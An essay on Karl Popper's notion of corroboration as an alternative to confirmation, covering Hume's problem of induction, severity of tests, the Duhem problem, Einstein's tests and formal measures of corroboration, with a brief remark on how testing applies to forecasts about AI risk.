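# Popper's corroboration as an alternative to confirmation, and what it can tell us about AI risk

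## What did Popper mean by corroboration?

Corroboration is the philosopher Karl Popper's name for a scientific theory's record of surviving serious attempts to refute it. He proposed it as a replacement for confirmation, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Philosophers usually understand this support as making the hypothesis more probable, but Popper thought that evidence never does this. On his view, a physicist who sees a theory pass a test learns that it passed that test, but not that it is true or even more likely to be true than before.

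Popper arrived at this position from a much older puzzle about learning from experience. He set the position out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the English version of a book he published in Vienna in 1934.

### Hume's problem and the appeal to probability

Induction is any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones that logic does not guarantee. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white is reasoning inductively. The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what could justify this step. Logic cannot, because the next swan could be black without contradiction. The past success of induction cannot justify it either, because expecting that success to continue is itself an inductive inference, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

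Popper preferred to put the difficulty as a regress. Suppose that some general principle of induction justifies the step from observed swans to all swans. If this principle were a truth of logic, there would be no problem of induction, so it must be a claim about the world. If experience supports it, then inferring it from experience takes a second principle of a higher order, which takes a third, and so on without end. The only other option is to accept the principle without any evidence, which is roughly what Immanuel Kant did, and Popper did not think that Kant had succeeded. According to Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Popper used a regress instead of a circle because he worried that critics would dismiss a charge of circularity as a confusion about self-reference, like the puzzle of the sentence "This sentence is false".

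Most philosophers of science who took Hume seriously kept induction anyway. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who built his account of science around probability, agreed that nobody could justify induction, but held that without it scientists would have no right to rank their theories above a poet's inventions. He thought induction delivers probability, not certainty. His principle was that the proportion of successes in the trials so far is close to the proportion that a long run of trials will settle on. He defended it pragmatically, by comparison with a man who wants to fish in an uncharted part of the sea. The man doesn't know whether there are any fish, but he will certainly catch none if he leaves his net in the boat. Norton finds this defence weak, because the fisherman may be giving up a better way of getting food, and because scientists use induction out of trust, not desperation.

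Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle (a group of philosophers who wanted to base all knowledge on logic and observation), treated the probability of a hypothesis as a logical relation between the hypothesis and the evidence. He held that a statement of the form "evidence *e* gives hypothesis *h* the probability *r*" is true or false by logic alone. In his system, however, every universal law has a probability of zero in a large enough universe, whatever the evidence. According to a later note by Popper, Carnap concluded that science could do without laws and predict new cases directly from other particular cases. Popper replied that scientists look for laws because they want to explain the world, and that a logic of science with no place for this fails to describe what they do.

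His main complaint applied to the whole approach. To call a theory probable is to go beyond the evidence just as surely as to call it true, so the regress starts again. Reichenbach's version also ran into trouble with the arithmetic. If a theory's probability is the share of observations that agree with it, then a theory that every second observation contradicts has a probability of one half, where any working scientist would call it refuted. (Reichenbach, reviewing the German edition, called its results completely untenable.)

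The regress argument does less damage to Carnap, because he treats statements of probability as truths of logic, which need no support from experience. Popper saw this and replied that "*h* has probability *r* relative to *e*" and "*e* is all the evidence available today" do not together imply that anyone should accept *h* to degree *r* today. That inference needs an extra rule, which he thought was another principle of induction, and a false one.

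### Conjecture and refutation

Popper accepted Hume's argument against induction in full, but denied that science had ever depended on induction. He argued that scientists make guesses and then try to prove them wrong, and that the second step takes only deductive logic.

The process begins with a conjecture, and it doesn't matter whether that comes from a dream or a table of data. Scientists deduce a prediction from the conjecture and other statements they already accept. If possible, they choose a prediction that does not follow from current theories, and ideally one that those theories contradict. Then they test it by observation. If the prediction fails, the theory is false and scientists need a new one. If it holds, the theory has passed for now, and they look for a harder test.

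Popper's favourite example was general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. In his survey of the theory the following year, Einstein gave three consequences that astronomers could check: a reddening of sunlight, a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury, and the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun. The theory predicts that light just grazing the Sun's edge is deflected by about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Treating light as a stream of particles falling under Newton's gravity gives about half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. Stars that close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so British astronomers photographed the star field around the eclipsed Sun in May 1919 and compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night. They reported a shift much nearer to Einstein's figure than to the Newtonian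 one.

What follows from this result depends on an asymmetry in logic. Write *T* for the theory and *P* for the prediction.

- If *T*, then *P*. Not *P*. Therefore not *T*.
- If *T*, then *P*. *P*. Therefore *T*.

The first argument, which logicians call modus tollens, is valid. The second is a fallacy, because *P* may hold for a reason unrelated to *T*. If the plates had shown no shift in the stars, and the astronomers had trusted them, they could have deduced that general relativity was wrong, granting the other assumptions behind the prediction. But the shift they reported did not let them deduce that the theory was right, since any number of other theories, including ones nobody has thought of, might predict the same 1.75 arcseconds.

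A simpler example is the universal statement "All swans are white," which covers every swan, anywhere, at any time. A single true report of a black swan contradicts it, but no number of reports of white swans entails it, since they cover only the swans somebody has looked at. Popper rested his whole account on the fact that particular observations can refute a universal law but never establish one. He admitted that a stubborn defender can always rescue a theory, for instance by adding a convenient assumption or by deciding that the black bird is not a swan. This breaks no rule of logic, so Popper proposed a rule of method against it, and much of his account depends on whether such a rule can work.

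### A report on past tests

Popper used corroboration to describe, without reintroducing induction, the standing of a theory that has passed its tests. In a note he added to the book in 1972, he defined a theory's degree of corroboration as a brief report on how it has stood up to tests and how severe those tests were.

An obvious objection is that calling a theory "well corroborated" is also a verdict on it, and so should fall into the same regress as calling it "probable". Popper answered that the verdict adds nothing to the theory and the observation reports that scientists have accepted. From these, anyone can work out by logic whether the reports contradict the theory, how open the theory was to contradiction, and how hard people tried to contradict it. Saying that general relativity passed the eclipse test of 1919 summarises an event, whereas saying that it is probably true makes a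 claim about every place and time in the universe. Popper's reply seems sound, though it works only because he made corroboration such a modest claim.

For Popper, a theory earns corroboration by surviving real attempts to refute it. Agreement with observations is not enough, because it is easy to invent any number of theories that fit a given set of them. The number of successes also matters little. Popper compared "All crows are black" with the value that the physicist Robert Millikan had measured for the charge of the electron. People have seen far more black crows than they have run oil-drop experiments like Millikan's, but his hypothesis is better corroborated because an exact number could so easily have turned out wrong. Popper worked for decades on the question of what makes a test severe.

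Corroboration also differs from probability in that a more exact claim can earn more of it. Compare "starlight bends near the Sun" with "starlight at the Sun's edge bends by about 1.75 arcseconds". The second statement can't be true unless the first is, so no evidence can make it the more probable of the two. But astronomers could more easily have shown the second to be wrong, and its success was what impressed people. Popper said that such a statement has more content, meaning that it rules out more. He argued that if scientists valued probability above everything else, they should say as little as possible. They want theories that have a lot of content and pass tests, so whatever a theory gains by passing them can't be probability.

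Corroboration is also comparative. In 1934 Popper thought that one could often say which of two theories was better corroborated, but could not in practice put a number on the degree of corroboration. He later came to think this was possible, at least in some cases. Even a highly corroborated theory loses that standing when a well-tested, repeatable experiment contradicts it, and later successes do not restore it.

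A report of a theory's corroboration applies to a particular time. Popper said that every statement of corroboration should carry a subscript identifying the observations it rests on. General relativity was better corroborated after the eclipse results than before, but reports from both times are correct because each describes the record as it stood then.

On this basis, Popper opened *Objective Knowledge* (1972) by claiming that he had solved the problem of induction. Salmon (1981) quotes this claim in *Rational Prediction* and then questions it. Popper argued that nobody can ever justify believing that a theory is true, or even probably true, but that people can sometimes justify preferring one theory to another because it has so far done better in tests and arguments. This is less than most people want from a solution, because an engineer who has to decide whether to rely on a theory tomorrow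 learns only how it has done up to today.

### Why Popper gave up the word "confirmation"

Popper's original German term was *Bewährung*, which suggests a thing or a person proving its worth under trial. He chose it as a neutral word, so that he could ask whether passing tests makes a theory more probable without presupposing an answer. Carnap, writing in English in 1936, translated it as "confirmation", which caught on. Popper disliked the translation because to confirm something is to make it firm or put it beyond doubt. In about 1939 he wrote to Carnap proposing "corroboration", a word he got from a colleague, H. N. Parton. Carnap declined, and Popper used "confirmation" himself for some years, on the grounds that words don't matter.

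Popper came to think that the choice of word mattered. Carnap went on to use "degree of confirmation" as another name for probability, so the word now implied that a theory becomes more probable by passing tests. Popper had coined his own term to leave that question open. By the time of the 1959 translation, he had gone back to "corroboration" for good.

### Falsifiable, corroborated and true

People often run these three words together, and Popper's position makes little sense unless they stay apart.

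A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, which depends only on the statement's logical form. A dry day tomorrow would contradict "It will rain here tomorrow", but no observation could contradict "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow". Nobody needs to have made the contradicting observation, or to expect it. Popper (1983) stressed in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that a refuted theory is still falsifiable. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, for example, is still a scientific hypothesis even though it is wrong.

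A true statement is one that corresponds to the facts, and its truth does not change over time, whereas a theory's corroboration can. If physicists decide today that a theory they accepted yesterday is false, they are saying that it was false yesterday too and that they were mistaken. Popper pointed out that we mark this difference in ordinary speech. We can say that a theory is hardly corroborated so far, but it would be odd to say that it is hardly true so far.

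A theory can be falsifiable and well corroborated but still false. Newton's theory of gravity was falsifiable from the day he published it, and by 1900 it had perhaps the best record of any theory in science. If Einstein was right, it was false the whole time. A true theory can also have no corroboration at all, because nobody has tested it.

Popper's account bears on AI risk because many of the most important claims about AI concern events that have not happened. Some people expect that AI systems much more capable than their developers will escape human control, while others expect that developers will keep them safe with methods similar to today's. Someone who believes in confirmation can try to reason from existing systems to future ones and assign a probability to either forecast. On Popper's account, neither forecast has a record of tests until someone derives a prediction from it that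 could fail and checks that prediction. The lack of a record counts no more against the alarming forecast than against the reassuring one. A catastrophe would be the most direct refutation of the claim that these systems will never cause one, but nobody should want to test the claim that way.

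## What makes an attempt at falsification serious?

Checking a prediction that could fail is not necessarily a hard test of a theory. Everyone may have expected the prediction to hold anyway, or the person checking may have looked only where it was bound to hold. Popper therefore counted a success as corroboration only if the prediction was risky, given what people already knew, and the tester was sincerely trying to refute the theory. Statisticians have inherited both demands. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) write in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* that statisticians in the tradition that began with Popper judge a test by whether it was an honest and stringent attempt to prove a hypothesis wrong.

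### Risky predictions

Popper judged how risky a prediction was against background knowledge, which is whatever the testers accept without question, perhaps only temporarily, while they test a hypothesis. Suppose a soothsayer tells a young woman that she will soon meet an interesting young man, and she does. The meeting was likely anyway, so Popper gave the soothsayer's theories no credit for predicting it.

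Popper's example of a risky prediction was the one that led to the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found one there. Another astronomer, James Challis, had already seen Neptune close to the calculated place but had taken it for a star. Given his background knowledge, another faint star in that part of the sky was quite probable, so he saw no significance in it. A moving body there would have been improbable unless Adams was right. Popper added that Galle's observation strongly supported Newton's theory even though it also follows from Einstein's, which contradicts Newton's. A prediction can therefore be risky even if more than one theory makes it.

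Popper also gave a formula for the severity of a test:

S = (p(e|h,b) − p(e|b)) / (p(e|h,b) + p(e|b))

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *e* the predicted result and *b* the background knowledge. p(e|b) is the probability of the result given the background knowledge alone, and p(e|h,b) is its probability given both the hypothesis and the background knowledge. The numerator is the difference the hypothesis makes to the probability of the result, and dividing by the denominator keeps S between −1 and 1.

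If the hypothesis entails the result, p(e|h,b) is 1. If the result has a probability of only 0.05 on background knowledge alone, S is 0.95 divided by 1.05, or about 0.90. If that probability is 0.9, as it might be for the soothsayer, S is 0.1 divided by 1.9, or about 0.05. Popper counted support as significant only if the hypothesis raises the probability of the result by more than 0.5, so an entailed result must have a probability below 0.5 on background knowledge alone.

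Popper's use of probabilities here is consistent with his rejection of confirmation, because p(e|b) and p(e|h,b) are probabilities of a result, and a high S does not make the hypothesis probable. In practice the formula is mostly useful for comparing tests, because the probabilities can be hard to calculate. No astronomer in 1846 could have calculated, without assuming Newton's theory, how probable it was that a planet would be found in that place.

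### Sincere testers

Popper thought that people who look for support for a theory will find it almost everywhere. Only a swan of another colour contradicts "All swans are white". White swans are consistent with it, but so are black ravens and red shoes. If every consistent case counted as support, people could find support for the theory without examining any swans.

Popper held that even a white swan does not necessarily support the theory that all swans are white. But suppose we have good reason to think that the bird on a certain pond is a black swan. If we look and find a white swan or a black cormorant, the theory has survived a real threat and may deserve some credit. Popper compared a proper test to an unfair exam that the examiner sets to fail the candidate.

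Corroboration depends on the tester's intentions, but refutation doesn't. A tourist who happens to see a black swan has refuted "All swans are white", but she hasn't corroborated "All swans are black", because she wasn't trying to refute that second claim.

Nothing in the formula for S refers to the tester. Popper admitted this difficulty, writing that "sincerity is not the kind of thing that lends itself to logical analysis". He thought philosophers could analyse most, but not all, of the difference between a real test and a search for support. A critic may reasonably ask why the tester's state of mind should matter. If a follower of Einstein and an opponent photograph the same eclipse with the same equipment, the stars will be in the same places on both plates.

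An attempt at falsification is serious partly because of which tests the tester chooses. *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (Mayo, 2006) quotes Popper's explanation that a serious attempt at refutation looks for faults where all our knowledge would lead us to expect them. Someone testing whether all swans are white is almost certain to find white ones in London parks, but takes a much bigger risk of refuting the hypothesis by going to a lake in Australia where travellers have reported black ones. Finding only white swans is less probable at the lake, given what we already know, so p(e|b) is lower there and the formula captures this part of sincerity.

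The formula for S doesn't account for results that a tester leaves out. Suppose a soothsayer makes a different prediction to each of twenty clients, and each prediction has a 0.05 chance of coming true by luck. One succeeds, and the soothsayer publicises only that one. Applying the formula to that prediction alone gives an S of about 0.90. Yet if the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty comes true by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. To correct this, *e* must describe everything the soothsayer did, including the nineteen failures, which refute any theory that entails all twenty predictions.

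On this reading, sincerity depends mostly on where testers look and whether they report everything they find. This makes Popper's requirement much less mysterious, and it explains why an opponent and a follower with the same plates and the same complete reports should get the same credit. Sincerity still cannot be judged by a formula, because nobody can tell from a report alone whether it is complete. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, later built an account of severity around the test procedure instead of the tester's attitude.

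### Why repeating a test adds less each time

The 1919 eclipse result impressed people, but a tenth set of eclipse photographs showing the same thing would impress them much less. Popper explained this by changes in background knowledge. Testers look first where they most expect to find a counterexample. If the theory survives there, they add the results to their background knowledge, and eventually they know of no place where a counterexample still seems likely.

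Suppose, using invented numbers, that the result has a probability of 0.05 before anyone has run the test, so S is about 0.90. Once the first success is part of background knowledge, a second might have a probability of 0.5, and S falls to about 0.33. After several more, the probability might be 0.9 and S about 0.05. Popper could therefore explain why scientists prefer a new kind of test to another run of an old one.

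But it is unclear why p(e|b) should rise. The result at one eclipse does not logically imply the same result at the next, and expecting the second because of the first looks very much like induction.

The rise does follow from the probability calculus if the theory's initial probability is above zero, say 0.01. Since the theory entails all the predicted results, the probability that any number of them all occur is at least 0.01. This probability is also the product of the probabilities of each result given the earlier ones. An endless product of such numbers can stay at or above 0.01 only if the numbers approach 1. So p(e|b) approaches 1, and S approaches zero. Popper could not use this argument because he held that universal laws have a probability of zero, which guarantees no positive lower bound for the product.

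Another reply fits Popper's philosophy better. After a few successes, scientists may conjecture that any competent photograph of an eclipse will show the shift, and accept this as background knowledge until something goes wrong. They haven't inferred the conjecture from the earlier results, so they haven't used induction. But S then drops to almost nothing in a single step instead of falling gradually. It also isn't clear why scientists should adopt the conjecture after the fifth success and not before the first, unless they think the successes are a reason to believe it.

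Norton makes a similar objection to the whole idea of a risky prediction. To call a prediction risky, we have to know what we should have expected without the theory, and he argues that this already requires the kind of rational prediction that Popper's account cannot provide. Popper has a good answer when a rival theory makes a definite prediction. Before the 1919 eclipse, for example, anyone could deduce from the Newtonian figure that a shift twice as large would be a surprise. But he has no such answer when the expectation comes only from earlier runs of the same test. He can report that scientists stop being impressed by further successes, but it is hard to see how he can justify their reaction.

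### What a failed prediction refutes

So far the tests have been successful ones. Failures raise a problem that goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists can hardly ever derive a testable prediction from a theory alone. They also need auxiliary hypotheses, which are further assumptions, for instance about how an instrument works or which objects are nearby. If *h* is the theory and *a* stands for all the auxiliary hypotheses, the argument runs:

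- If *h* and *a*, then *e*. Not *e*. Therefore *h* and *a* are not both true.

A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false, but logic alone can't show which. Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted from the known planets. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every large body near Uranus, and Galle's discovery of Neptune in 1846 showed that they were right. Le Verrier later tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing an unknown planet close to the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and general relativity explained the orbit without it. The logical situation was the same in both cases, but the fault lay in an auxiliary hypothesis only in the case of Uranus.

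Popper accepted much of Duhem's argument. He agreed that scientists can sometimes test only a whole system of assumptions and then have to guess which one is at fault, but he denied that this is always so. If a prediction doesn't depend on some part of a theory, its failure doesn't count against that part. Physicists have sometimes traced a failure to one assumption, as they did when they gave up the law of parity, according to which the same laws govern a process and its mirror image.

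For the remaining cases, Popper relied on his rule against ad hoc rescue, which means adding an assumption that does nothing except remove a theory's conflict with observation. Scientists may add an auxiliary hypothesis to save a theory only if the new system is easier to refute than the old one. Both of Le Verrier's planets meet this condition because he said where astronomers should look for them, but a planet that no instrument could ever detect would not. The rule does not determine which assumption is true, and Popper did not intend it to.

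Popper's own example shows that the rule can be hard to apply, because a hypothesis can look ad hoc for years when nobody has worked out what follows from it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, to explain why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. Popper wrote in 1934 that this hypothesis had no testable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that the hypothesis was testable. Popper conceded the mistake but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity.

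### Einstein and the ether-drift experiments

The experiment that FitzGerald and Lorentz were trying to explain is also the background to a good test of Popper's rules. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium called the ether. If the Earth moves through the ether, the speed of light should vary slightly with direction, an effect called ether drift. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and did not find it, and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity rules it out. But in 1925 Dayton C. Miller reported that he had detected ether drift, using parts of the 1887 apparatus. Physicists could not easily ignore him because he was president of the American Physical Society.

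Popper told this story in a 1967 interview as an example of the critical attitude. As he remembered it, Einstein said at once that he would give up his theory if Miller's results held up. Norton checked what Einstein wrote in 1926 and found this account incomplete. Einstein did write that the theory of relativity could not survive if further work confirmed Miller's results, but he immediately added that there was "as good as no probability at all" that Miller was correct. He listed technical reasons, advised his readers to bet against Miller, and said he would happily take such a bet himself. Norton concludes that Einstein's concession was rather empty.

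This seems a little harsh. Popper's rules required scientists either to accept an experiment that others can repeat or to reject it in the light of counter-experiments, so Einstein did not have to abandon relativity as soon as one physicist reported a contrary result. He had said publicly which result would refute his theory. The suggestion that Miller's measurements were faulty could also be tested. Other physicists who looked for the drift over the next few years did not find it, and a 1955 reanalysis of Miller's records attributed his readings to chance and temperature differences.

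Norton is right about the bet, though. Einstein was betting on how future experiments would turn out, and he was almost certain of the answer. Popper's account allowed him to wait for more experiments and defend his theory in the meantime, but it gave him no grounds for such confidence. Reichenbach had objected in 1935 that scientists are never certain of the observations that refute a theory either, so a refutation also involves a judgement of probability. Einstein was making such a judgement about Miller's data.

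An earlier episode makes it unclear whether Einstein was trying to refute his own theories. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann published a first version of general relativity. That June, Einstein and Michele Besso calculated what it implied for Mercury. The orbit was turning by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and the new theory accounted for only 18 of them. According to Norton, Einstein made no known negative comment about this result, and he kept the theory for another two years, until its other failures had accumulated. Norton argues that new theories need such stubbornness because if a theory's own author abandons it, nobody else will save it.

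Popper also allowed that scientists who give up a theory too quickly never find out what it can do. His requirement of sincerity is easier to defend if it applies to a scientific community rather than to each of its members. According to Popper, Miller had always opposed Einstein, so someone was looking hard for faults in relativity whatever Einstein himself was doing.

### Predicting a result or fitting one afterwards

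In November 1915 Einstein found that his final equations accounted for the full 43-arcsecond discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years, and many people feel that a theory deserves less credit for explaining a known fact than for predicting a new one.

Predicting a new result is sometimes a more serious test of a theory than fitting known data, because nobody can have adjusted the theory to fit a result that wasn't known yet. Suppose a scientist draws a curve through five measurements, using an equation with five adjustable numbers. She can find such an equation for any five points, so the curve was bound to fit. If the curve also passes through a sixth point that she measures later, it has passed a test it could easily have failed.

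Unlike the curve, Einstein's equations of 1915 contained no adjustable number that he could have set to produce Mercury's 43 arcseconds. A known fact can therefore provide a hard test, and the soothsayer's prediction, though new, provided an easy one. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, makes the general point that novelty and severity are imperfectly correlated.

Popper's formula handles known facts badly if we apply it literally. A fact that everyone accepts is already part of background knowledge, so p(e|b) is 1, S is zero, and general relativity gets no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. We can fix this by taking the fact out of the background and asking how probable it would be without it. Mercury's orbit then becomes a severe test of general relativity, as it should. But the same fix gives an equally high S to a theory that somebody designed to yield 43 arcseconds.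 To tell the two apart, we seem to have to ask how each scientist arrived at the theory.

Norton objects to this step. He says that someone who asks how good the evidence for evolution is wants to see the evidence, and it makes no difference whether biologists collected it through careful conjectures and refutations or haphazardly. He thinks it equally strange that the same hypothesis should be admissible if its author didn't know the facts and inadmissible if its author did. If something is wrong with a hypothesis devised to fit the facts, a believer in induction should find that the evidence supports it only weakly.

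This is a strong objection to any rule that makes the date of a discovery matter for its own sake. Popper can meet much of it by defining an ad hoc hypothesis as one with no testable consequences beyond the facts it was meant to explain. Whether a hypothesis is ad hoc then depends on what it implies, so two people who arrive at it by different routes get the same verdict. History matters only as a clue to whether a theory was adjusted to fit the facts. If we can see from the theory itself that it couldn't have been, we don't need to know what its author knew. Often we can't see this, and a prediction recorded in advance is the best sign we have that the theory wasn't adjusted to fit.

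The same question comes up in current research on preregistration, the practice of filing hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before a study begins. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, but not in Popper's, which concerns the theory and what it predicts. This is plausible for Popper's formula, since anyone can calculate S afterwards from *h*, *e* and *b*. It is less plausible for his requirement of sincerity, because a researcher who has filed a plan will find it harder to report one success and hide nineteen failures.

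### The Problem of the Big Test

Popper said that scientists should tentatively accept a theory when it has stood up to the most severe tests they can design. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom points out that the most severe test of any hypothesis is to carry out every possible test of it. He calls this difficulty the Problem of the Big Test.

Popper's formula shows why. Suppose a theory entails ten independent results, each with a probability of 0.5 on background knowledge. Each test alone has an S of about 0.33, but the ten results together have a probability of about 0.001, so a single test consisting of all ten has an S of about 0.998. Adding another test can never lower S. Demanding the severest test therefore means demanding every possible test, and nobody can carry out all of them for a law that covers the whole universe.

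The problem is worse on one reading of Popper that Rowbottom finds in a passage from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. On this reading, a theory stops having any degree of corroboration when somebody devises a new severe test that has not yet been carried out. General relativity could then lose its degree of corroboration just because a physicist designed a better telescope. But Rowbottom argues that the Big Test is also a problem on the usual reading, where a theory keeps its degree of corroboration until the next test is done.

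A Popperian can reply that "possible" should mean possible for these scientists, with the instruments, time and money they have. The demand is then finite, but hardly any theory would meet it, because researchers always leave some feasible tests undone. It seems better not to require the severest possible tests. Popper's minimum for significant support already lets a test count without being the severest available, and scientists can still compare two theories by the tests that have been applied to both. They then have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough, because neither the formula nor the demand for sincerity settles that.

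## Can the degree of corroboration be measured?

In 1934 Popper left it to scientists to judge how well a theory had stood up to its tests. Two scientists could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about how strongly the results corroborated the theory. Twenty years later Popper proposed a formula for measuring corroboration, hoping to show that it has degrees and that these degrees are not probabilities.

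Such a measure could be useful even to researchers who have never read Popper. A drug trial usually tests the hypothesis that the drug works no better than a placebo. If the data don't contradict that hypothesis, researchers following the standard textbook approach conclude only that the trial failed to demonstrate an effect. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, points out that this leaves open whether the result supports the hypothesis of no effect. A degree of corroboration might answer that question.

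### Why a probability would not do

Popper used a die to argue that degree of corroboration is not the same as probability. Suppose we learn only that a roll came up even. This raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and undermines "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. If degree of corroboration were the same as probability, "not six" would be better corroborated than "six" even though the evidence undermines it, which Popper thought absurd.

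Popper suspected that people were confusing a quantity with a change in that quantity, as they once confused velocity with acceleration. He wanted to measure the change that the tests had made.

Batens, in *Some proposals for the solution of the Carnap-Popper discussion on 'inductive logic'*, argues that Carnap and Popper were measuring different things under one name. An engineer planning a bridge needs to know how certain a hypothesis is, which Carnap's probability is meant to measure. A theoretical scientist also wants hypotheses with a lot of content, and needs to know how much the facts support them, however improbable they were at the start.

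### Popper's conditions and his formula

Popper set out what a measure of corroboration should do before he proposed one. His main conditions were roughly these:

- The score is positive if the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable, negative if it makes the evidence less probable, and zero if it makes no difference.
- A hypothesis that the evidence refutes scores −1, the minimum.
- The maximum score for a hypothesis is its content, 1 − p(h), and it scores this if the evidence proves it.
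- For hypotheses with a lot of content, the score rises with their power to explain the evidence.
- If two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the one that is more probable given the evidence scores higher.
- If the hypothesis entails the evidence, the score is higher the less probable the evidence was, and also higher the more probable the hypothesis was.

The formula he published in 1954 satisfies all of them:

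c(h,e) = (p(e|h) − p(e)) / (p(e|h) + p(e) − p(h)p(e|h))

Here p(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and all the probabilities are conditional on background knowledge. The formula differs from Popper's severity formula only in the last term of the denominator, which is the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true. For the die, "six" scores 0.375 and "not six" about −0.18, so they are now in the right order. Popper considered the exact formula unimportant. He cared more about the conditions and the fact that a single measure could satisfy them all.

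The formula requires probabilities that, as Popper admitted, logic alone can't supply for most hypotheses, but he thought that statistical hypotheses were an exception. Suppose a million tosses of a coin produce heads with a frequency within 0.00135 of one half. A fair coin would do this with a probability of 0.993. If every frequency was equally probable beforehand, a report of this result had a probability of only 0.0027, and the hypothesis that the coin is fair scores about 0.995. With a hundred tosses, a fair coin has the same 0.993 chance of landing within 0.135 of one half, but this vaguer report had a probability of 0.27, and the score is about 0.57. (Popper printed 0.76, apparently because he forgot to double the margin.) The larger sample deserves the higher score, but Batens objects that deduction can't justify the assumption of equal probabilities.

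### The bolder hypothesis scores lower

Suppose a bold hypothesis and a cautious one both entail a result that has a probability of 0.1. The bold hypothesis has a probability of 0.01 and the cautious one 0.05.

- Bold: (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1 − 0.01) = 0.9/1.09, or about 0.83.
- Cautious: (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.1 − 0.05) = 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86.

The bold hypothesis has more content but scores lower. Popper wanted the opposite, since he had written that a theory's content determines how well corroborated it can become. Sprenger points out that whenever two hypotheses raise a result's probability equally, Popper's formula gives the higher score to the one that was more probable beforehand.

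Popper could reply that bold hypotheses usually make riskier predictions. If the cautious hypothesis entailed only a vaguer result with a probability of 0.3, it would score 0.56, far below 0.83. He could also reply that the bold hypothesis has a higher maximum score, 0.99 compared with 0.95, but this is a weaker reply because a hypothesis reaches its maximum only when the evidence proves it, and no evidence proves a universal law. So more content can raise a theory's score, but only through the predictions the theory makes.

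Díez is harsher in *On Popper's strong inductivism (or strongly inconsistent anti-inductivism)* (2011). He argues that when a hypothesis predicts the evidence, any measure that meets two of Popper's conditions is qualitatively indistinguishable from the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. He concludes that Popper's opposition to induction is inconsistent. The example is consistent with his argument. Given the result, the bold hypothesis has a probability of 0.1 and the cautious one 0.5, so they are ranked the same way as by Popper's scores.

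The two orders can differ, though, when hypotheses predict different results. Suppose that a third hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 and entails a result whose probability is 0.4. Given that result, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, which is higher than the bold hypothesis's 0.1, but its score is also 0.5, which is lower than the bold hypothesis's 0.83. Popper's measure is therefore not equivalent to probability. But when two rivals both predict the outcome of the same test, it ranks them in the same order as their probabilities given that outcome.

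### Irrelevant conjunctions

Popper accepted this ranking because, if extra content were enough to raise a theory's corroboration, physicists could improve any theory by attaching untested claims to it. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunctions. For example, the wave theory of light, with some auxiliary hypotheses, entails the pattern of light and dark bands that appears when light passes through two narrow slits. Sprenger imagines someone adding the claim that the chicken came before the egg. The enlarged theory still entails the bands, and it has more content because it rules out more.

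Popper faced the problem when C. L. Hamblin suggested a different formula, the logarithm to base 2 of p(e|h)/p(e), which gives both hypotheses in the example a score of about 3.3. Because the formula does not include p(h), a theory that entails the evidence keeps its full score no matter how many irrelevant claims are added. Popper thought Hamblin's formula was a good measure of explanatory power but not of corroboration. He insisted that, of two hypotheses entailing the same result, the more probable one must score higher. Adding an irrelevant claim makes a hypothesis less probable, so it also lowers its corroboration score.

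But the bold hypothesis in the example could be an irrelevant conjunction. If we attach an unrelated claim with a probability of 0.2 to the cautious hypothesis, the combination has a probability of 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. This combination should score lower than the cautious hypothesis alone. If the bold hypothesis is instead an exact and unified theory like general relativity, Popper's remarks about content suggest that it should score higher. The formula gives 0.83 in both cases because the three probabilities are the same.

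### Sprenger's two impossibility results

Sprenger proved that no other formula can solve this problem if it uses only p(e|h), p(e) and p(h), a restriction he calls Formality. Formality has the advantage that scientists who agree on these probabilities must also agree on the degree of corroboration.

His two requirements about content are modest. Both concern pairs of hypotheses that raise the probability of the evidence to the same level, where one hypothesis was less probable beforehand and neither was more probable than 1/2. Weak Informativity requires that in at least one such pair, the less probable hypothesis scores at least as high as the other. Strong Informativity requires that it scores higher in at least one such pair.

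Weak Informativity conflicts with the Weak Law of Likelihood, which applies to two hypotheses, A and B, that can't both be true. Under this law, A scores higher than B if the evidence is at least as probable when A is true as when B is true, and no more probable when A is false than when B is false, with a difference in at least one of these comparisons.

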